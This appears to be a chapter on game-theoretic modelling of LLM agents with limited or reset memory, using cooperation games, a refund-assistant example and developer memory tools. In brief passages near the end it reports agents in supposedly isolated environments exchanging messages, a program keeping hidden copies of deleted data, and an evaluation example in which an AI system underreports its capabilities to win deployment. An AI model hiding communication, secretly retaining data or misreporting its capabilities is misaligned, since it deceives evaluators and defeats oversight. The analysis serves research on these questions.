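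To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. The length of the prompt had not changed, so length alone cannot explain the decline. However, the replacement both removed past defections and added a long record of trust. Replacing the old rounds with neutral text of the same length would have separated these two effects.

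Agents that saw two rounds also played agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer window cooperated less than its partner, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B. Asking agents to reason first often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the trust game when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

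Training Mistral-7B on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds raised its cooperation rate at 80 rounds to between 95.9% and 100% in all four games. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the style of reasoning matters. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. With three runs per setting, some averages are very uncertain. For example, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time in the traveler's dilemma at 40 rounds, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points.

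Other recent experiments use windows but do not compare many lengths. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), each model on a social network sees its neighbours' actions and payoffs from the previous round, much like the narrower of the two windows above. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the format in which models receive their memory, among other features of the prompt. Models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against each other or against fixed strategies that include tit-for-tat. An agent that knows the game's length can earn 32 against tit-for-tat by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, compared with 30 for constant cooperation and 14 for constant defection. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar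 design with newer models, including gpt-5.2 and claude-haiku-4-5.

### Text that is absent and text that is unused

A model may fail to respond to an old round because the text is no longer in its context or because it ignores text that is still there. The behaviour can look the same in both cases, but the graph has an edge from the old round to the current decision only when the text is in the context. If the model ignores that text, the edge remains, and the decision rule gives the same probabilities to actions in contexts that differ only in that text.

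An experimenter can test whether a model uses an old round by changing only that round in the prompt. If the probabilities of the model's actions never change, the model is not using that round. Replacing records in the trust game was a test of this kind, and it showed that the models did use the older rounds. A model can also mention old text without changing its action. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B and some other models referred to defections in up to about 90% of their reasoning traces but still cooperated at high rates.

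It matters to the other players whether an old defection has left Alice's context or she is only ignoring it. If Bob knows that the defection has left her context and that nothing else records it, he can be sure she won't punish it. If she still has the text but has ignored it so far, a new instruction could make her respond to it in the next round. Removing the text therefore gives Bob a stronger guarantee than training her to ignore it.

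A model may also read old text unreliably. We can draw this with a chance node between the old action and the later decision, like the signal that was right nine times out of ten. A chance node also works when the window is limited by length of text instead of number of rounds. How many rounds fit then depends on how much the players write, so Bob might push an old defection out of Alice's context with a few long messages. Because the edges of a MAID cannot change during play, the chance node would show the old action while its text still fits and a blank afterwards.

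## An AI assistant whose memory is cleared between sessions

A reset removes all the old text at once, whereas the limited window in the previous section loses it gradually. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If any information does survive a reset, the graph has to show what it is.

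### Four things a reset can remove or leave

Suppose a customer contacts a shop's AI assistant twice about the same broken kettle. In each session the assistant decides whether to issue a refund, which gives two decision nodes, Issue_1 and Issue_2. By the second session, the assistant may or may not still have each of the following:

| What survives | How the graph shows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
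| A past observation | an edge from a chance node that the first session saw to Issue_2 | the customer's photo of the kettle |
| A past action | an edge from Issue_1 to Issue_2 | whether the first session issued the refund |
| The session number | a node with the value 1 or 2 and an edge to that session's decision | a line in the prompt, "second contact" |
| A note | a new decision node in the first session, with an edge to Issue_2 | "refund issued on Monday" |

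Unlike the other three, the session number contains nothing about what happened in the first session, so no path leads to it from Issue_1. A note can contain anything the assistant knew in the first session, but only if the assistant chose to write it down.

A complete reset deletes all four. The graph then has no edge into either decision.

### Why the two sessions share a rule

A language model turns the text in its context into probabilities for what it writes next. If the same model starts both sessions with the same instructions and receives the same message from the customer, it is equally likely to grant the refund each time. The two sessions therefore share one decision rule, as the absent-minded driver's two junctions do, and their answers can differ only by chance.

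Any difference in the text between sessions is an observation, so the same rule can lead to different actions. For example, the customer might mention an earlier chat, or the program might insert the date. If the developer changes the model or its instructions between sessions, the sessions no longer share a rule.

### A refund that should happen once

Suppose that issuing the refund exactly once is worth 1, never issuing it is worth 0, and issuing it twice is worth −1. If the assistant issues it with probability p in each session, its expected utility is

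2p(1 − p) − p² = 2p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3:

| Probability of issuing | Once | Twice | Never | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A model that always gives its most probable answer has a pure policy, so its best option is never to issue the refund. A single coin toss before both sessions doesn't help either, because the sessions would then act alike.

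The second session takes place whatever the assistant did in the first, whereas the driver may never reach the second junction. An assistant with no other information is therefore equally likely to be in either session, whatever rule it follows. If the other session issues the refund with probability 1/3, issuing it now is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and holding back is also worth 1/3, so there is no reason to depart from the rule in either session.

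More sessions make the problem harder. With ten sessions, if each refund after the first lowers the payoff by 2, the best probability of giving a refund in each session is about 0.044, and the expected utility falls to 0.21.

### Knowing the session number

An assistant that knows the session number can issue the refund in the first session and refuse it in the second. This gives the highest possible payoff, 1, without any memory. In the second session, the assistant does not need a record of what it did in the first, because it can work that out from the rule.

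The assistant needs to be able to tell the two sessions apart, but it doesn't need to know which came first. Suppose the sessions take place on consecutive days and the prompt contains the date. The rule "issue refunds only on even dates" then gives exactly one refund, except at the end of some months, when two odd dates fall in a row and the customer gets no refund.

An assistant that infers the past from its rule can be wrong if an action fails. Suppose the payment system rejects one refund in ten. If the assistant sees only the session number, it won't try again in the second session even if the first refund was rejected, so its expected utility is 0.9. If it could see the customer's account instead, it would try again after a failure, and its expected utility would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

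Knowing the session number also cannot make up for a lost observation. In a variant of the example, half of all claims are false, only the first session sees the photo that shows whether a claim is true, and only the second can make payments. A justified refund has a utility of 1, an unjustified one −1, and a refusal 0. Without the photo, issuing the refund and refusing it both have an expected utility of 0, even if the second session knows its number. An edge from the photo to Issue_2 would raise the maximum expected utility to 0.5.

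### A note that may get lost

Suppose that in the original refund example, the assistant writes "refund issued" in a file whenever it issues a refund, and the system loses this note with probability x. We can draw the loss as a chance node, File, between the note and Issue_2, whose value is either the note or a blank. The file is always blank in the first session, so an assistant that finds it blank cannot tell whether this is the first session, an earlier session issued no refund, or the note was lost.

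The assistant should never issue a refund when it finds the note. Let p be the probability that it issues one when it finds a blank. If the first session issues the refund, the total is 1 unless the system loses the note and the second session issues it again. If the first session holds back, the second issues the refund with probability p. The expected utility is

p[(1 − x) + x(1 − 2p)] + (1 − p)p = 2p − (1 + 2x)p².

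This is highest at p = 1/(1 + 2x), where it also equals 1/(1 + 2x). The maximum is 1 if the note always survives, 0.83 at x = 0.1, and 1/3 if the note never survives, as before.

An assistant that trusted its notes completely would use p = 1 and get 1 − 2x. At x = 0.1 this is 0.8, only slightly below the best. But if someone deleted the whole file, it would issue every refund twice and get −1.

What the first session writes makes a difference too. In this table, the assistant uses its best rule for each kind of note:

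| What the first session writes | If there is no note | If there is a note | Expected utility | At x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund issued", if it issued one | issue with probability 1/(1 + 2x) | hold back | 1/(1 + 2x) | 0.83 |
| Only that a session took place | hold back | issue | 1 − x, for x up to 1/2 | 0.90 |
| Whether it issued a refund, in either case | issue with probability 1/3 | issue if none was issued | 1 − 2x/3 | 0.93 |

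The second kind of note does better than the first, although it doesn't record refunds. It works as a session number, so the assistant can wait for the second session. If the note then gets lost, the customer receives no refund instead of two, which is the cheaper mistake. The third kind combines both advantages. An agent should therefore record both what it has done and what it has not done.

The order in which the assistant writes the note and issues the refund matters for the same reason. Suppose the assistant trusts its notes and, with probability y, a crash interrupts the first session between these two steps. If it issues the refund first, a crash leads to a second refund, and the expected utility is 1 − 2y. If it writes the note first, a crash leaves the customer without a refund, and the expected utility is 1 − y.

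A note doesn't help if the customer opens two chats at the same moment, because the graph would need an edge from each session to the other, which would form a cycle. The assistant is back at 1/3 unless something outside the sessions, such as the payment system, blocks the second refund.

An assistant that decides what to write in its notes must use the same convention when it writes them and when it later reads them, like the agent that saw a coin and left itself a note. A developer can fix that convention in advance by putting it in the instructions.

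### How agents carry information across a reset

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways to restore some of the missing edges:

| Method | What it adds to the graph | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the old context | a node with edges from past observations and actions, and an edge to each later decision | whatever the summary leaves out |
| Clearing only the results of tool calls | nothing new, but the edges from past actions stay | the old results, unless the agent fetches them again |
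| File of standing instructions | a node that every session observes | everything that happened in earlier sessions |
| File of the agent's own notes | a decision to write, and a node that later sessions observe | what the agent did not write or does not load |
| Log that the agent can search | a decision to look, and a node showing what it finds | events it does not look up |

Developers call the first method compaction. OpenAI's version replaces the old text with a smaller, encrypted item that holds the important parts of the agent's state and reasoning. The item is not meant to be readable by people, so a developer cannot tell which past events it preserves by reading it. The developer has to test this by changing old events, as with the old rounds in the previous section. A compaction that the developer triggers by hand also drops any tools added earlier in the conversation, so the agent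 loses the actions they allowed unless the developer supplies the tools again.

Clearing tool results separates past actions from past observations almost exactly as the graph does. According to a guide by Anthropic, this method drops old results that the agent can fetch again but keeps the record of the call. The assistant would still know that it had looked at the customer's account, but not what it saw there. However, when announcing the feature, Anthropic described it as clearing "stale tool calls and results". If the record of the call that issued the refund were also cleared, the graph would lose the edge from Issue_1 too.

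Standing instructions survive a reset, but an assistant cannot use them to tell sessions apart. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes between the instructions that a user writes for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and the notes that the model writes for itself. The program loads the instructions at the start of each session, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the notes. The agent can open its other files when it needs them. It therefore does not see a note listed far down a long index unless it looks for it, and the probability x rises as earlier sessions write more. The notes also stay on one machine, so there is no edge between sessions on different computers.

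Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a customer service example in which a model opens its memory directory and finds a file on refund policies. This file would not solve the refund problem, because both sessions would read the same policy and still share one rule. Solving it requires a record of this customer's case. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends a progress log of what the agent has done and what remains, which corresponds to the third and best kind of note in the table above. It also recommends a special first session to set up the memory files. Because that session has its own instructions, it also has its own decision rule.

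When a developer switches on the memory tool, the model automatically receives instructions to read its memory directory first, record its progress and "ASSUME INTERRUPTION". This fixes part of the convention for writing and reading notes. It also discourages the model from leaving its notes until the end, when a crash might prevent it from writing them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* reports a similar change in the Claude apps, where the model now adds to its memory during a chat instead of summarising the chat afterwards. Users can pause or reset this memory, so an edge in the diagram that exists for one user may be missing for another.

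Developers do not treat these notes as fully reliable. OpenAI's *Memories*, a guide for its programming agent Codex, advises users to keep required rules in separate documents rather than rely on memories alone. The memory feature in Codex was also off by default.

With a searchable log, nobody has to decide in advance what to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that summaries, notes and deletions all involve irreversible choices, and that it is hard to know which details an agent will need later. Anthropic's hosted agents therefore keep a complete record of events outside the context and can request any part of it. In the graph, searching this record is like the follower's decision to look at the leader's move. The information is available, but the agent has to suspect that there is something worth finding, and an assistant that believes it is in the first session has little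 reason to search.

### Forgetting on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants the edges to be missing. Tewolde and colleagues report an example by Vincent Conitzer, in which an AI driving assistant steps in whenever the driver makes a serious error. To do this well, the assistant must judge how skilled the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about individuals.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this restriction can reduce the assistant's payoff. Half of all drivers are good and make one serious error per trip, while the other half are bad and make two. The assistant steps in at every error and can also limit the car's speed for a while. Limiting the speed gains 1 with a bad driver and loses 1.5 with a good one. Two out of three interventions involve a bad driver, so an assistant without memory should limit the speed every time. It gains 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17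 per intervention on average, or 0.25 per trip.

If the assistant remembered its earlier interventions, it would wait for the second error, which only bad drivers make, and gain 0.5 per trip. A session counter would work just as well. But a count of 2 would show that the driver is bad, so in this case even the session number is information about an individual.

Other systems might forget selectively. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes its records of patients it finds unsuitable. We can represent this with a chance node whose value is the patient's record if the patient was suitable and blank otherwise. A blank means either that the system rejected the patient or never examined them, so it might examine the same patient again.

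*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses how someone who delegates a task to an AI system whose aims may conflict with their own can benefit if the system cannot tell a test from the real task.

Tewolde and colleagues argue in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that deliberate forgetting is easier to model than human forgetting because it follows predictable rules, and they give this as a reason to study forgetful AI agents. This holds for a complete reset or a deletion rule like the medical system's, but less so for summaries and notes whose content the model chooses, because a developer cannot predict what they will contain. A chance node or a writing decision represents these more accurately than simply including or omitting an edge.

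### Channels that the diagram omits

Leaving out an edge is a strong assumption, and it may be wrong. The second session might learn what the first did from a lower balance on the shop's account, or from a customer who thanks it for yesterday's refund. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that agents in supposedly isolated environments had exchanged messages.

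In the refund example, overlooking a channel does little harm. Suppose the second session has a one-in-ten chance of finding out about an earlier refund. This is equivalent to a note that gets lost with probability 0.9, so the best expected utility rises from 0.33 to 1/2.8 ≈ 0.36. A developer who didn't know about the channel and kept p = 1/3 would also get 0.36, to two decimal places.

The harm is greater when a designer relies on the agent forgetting. Alice could trust the investment bot Bobble only because it could not tell whether the free trial was over, and it might be able to work that out from a date in its prompt. Clearing an agent's context also does not delete a log stored elsewhere, so the agent has forgotten only if it cannot read the log.

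*Conditional Recall* (2025) treats forgetting as a kind of commitment, and notes that a program could keep hidden copies of what it claims to have deleted. It proposes running agents in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running in them. This would give other players a reason to believe that the information was deleted, but would not cover information that had already left the protected area, for example in a message to another agent.

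A modeller who is unsure whether a channel exists should usually draw it. An agent can ignore an observation edge, but leaving out a real channel makes the agent look less capable than it is. Drawing the channel with a chance node also shows how much depends on the channel.

Varying what happens in the first session can also reveal some of these channels. If the second session, given the same text, issues refunds at different rates depending on whether the first issued one, information is passing from the first session to the second. Equal rates don't rule out a channel that the agent doesn't yet use.

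### Who knows that the assistant forgets

Even if a diagram has the right edges, its analysis depends on all the agents knowing the diagram. The calculation for the two refund sessions, for instance, holds only if whoever chooses the rule knows about the resets. An assistant that thought each session was the only one would always issue the refund and get −1, which is worse than never issuing it. The instruction to assume interruption corrects this kind of mistake and also serves as a reminder to take notes.

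Other players may also be wrong about the assistant's memory. Suppose a dishonest customer has already received a refund and considers asking for another. Getting it is worth 1 to him, and a refusal costs him 1 because the shop closes his account. An assistant that remembers the first refund refuses, and one that has forgotten it pays. The customer's payoff depends on the assistant's memory and on what he believes about it:

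| | He thinks it remembers | He thinks it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers | does not ask, 0 | asks and is refused, −1 |
| It forgets | does not ask, 0 | asks and is paid, 1 |

He decides whether to ask based on whether he believes the assistant remembers. Its actual memory affects only what happens if he asks. A shop could therefore deter him from asking by making him think the assistant remembers, even if it doesn't.

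An ordinary MAID can represent the customer's uncertainty about whether the assistant remembers with a chance node, Memory, which the assistant observes and the customer does not. If the assistant remembers with probability r, the customer's expected payoff from asking is 1 − 2r, so he asks when r is below 1/2. John Harsanyi introduced this method of treating uncertainty about a game. The method assumes that all players agree on r.

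*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. An incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID, is a collection of subjective MAIDs, one of which describes the real situation. Each subjective MAID consists of a game and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the collection. These distributions represent what the agents believe about the game and about each other's beliefs. Agents must know their own beliefs but may be wrong about everything else. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the true description.

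The top right cell of the table needs two subjective MAIDs. The first is the true one, and its graph has the edge from Issue_1 to Issue_2. In the second, the edge is missing, and both the assistant and the customer are certain that it is missing. The assistant is actually certain of the first MAID, while the customer is certain of the second. The customer is therefore wrong about the assistant's memory and beliefs.

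Foxabbott and colleagues' own example is an evaluation of an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low capabilities. It gets a utility of 1 if a human evaluator deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. The evaluator can see the system's real capabilities and is testing its honesty. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying the system.

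The system believes that she cannot see its capabilities and that she wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. If this were true, it should always report low capabilities. In the real game, she then rejects it whenever its capabilities are high. Its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas honesty would have given it 1. The mistake also lowers her payoff from 1 to 0.9.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams (2014)* also builds on MAIDs to describe agents with conflicting beliefs, such as two agents who disagree about a third. Foxabbott and colleagues say that it still assumes a common prior, meaning that agents' beliefs differ only because they have different information.

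Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs have Nash equilibria, but they consider these unrealistic when agents hold inconsistent beliefs. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to what the others actually do, even if the agent could not predict this from its own beliefs about the game. They therefore propose a version in which beliefs about beliefs stop at some finite depth, and one finds best responses at the deepest level first, then works upwards. The dishonest customer believes that the assistant forgets and will pay every claim, so his best response is to ask. The real assistant remembers, and its best response is to refuse.

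The proof that an equilibrium exists relies on perfect recall, so it does not cover an assistant that loses its memory between sessions and also faces customers who are wrong about what it remembers.
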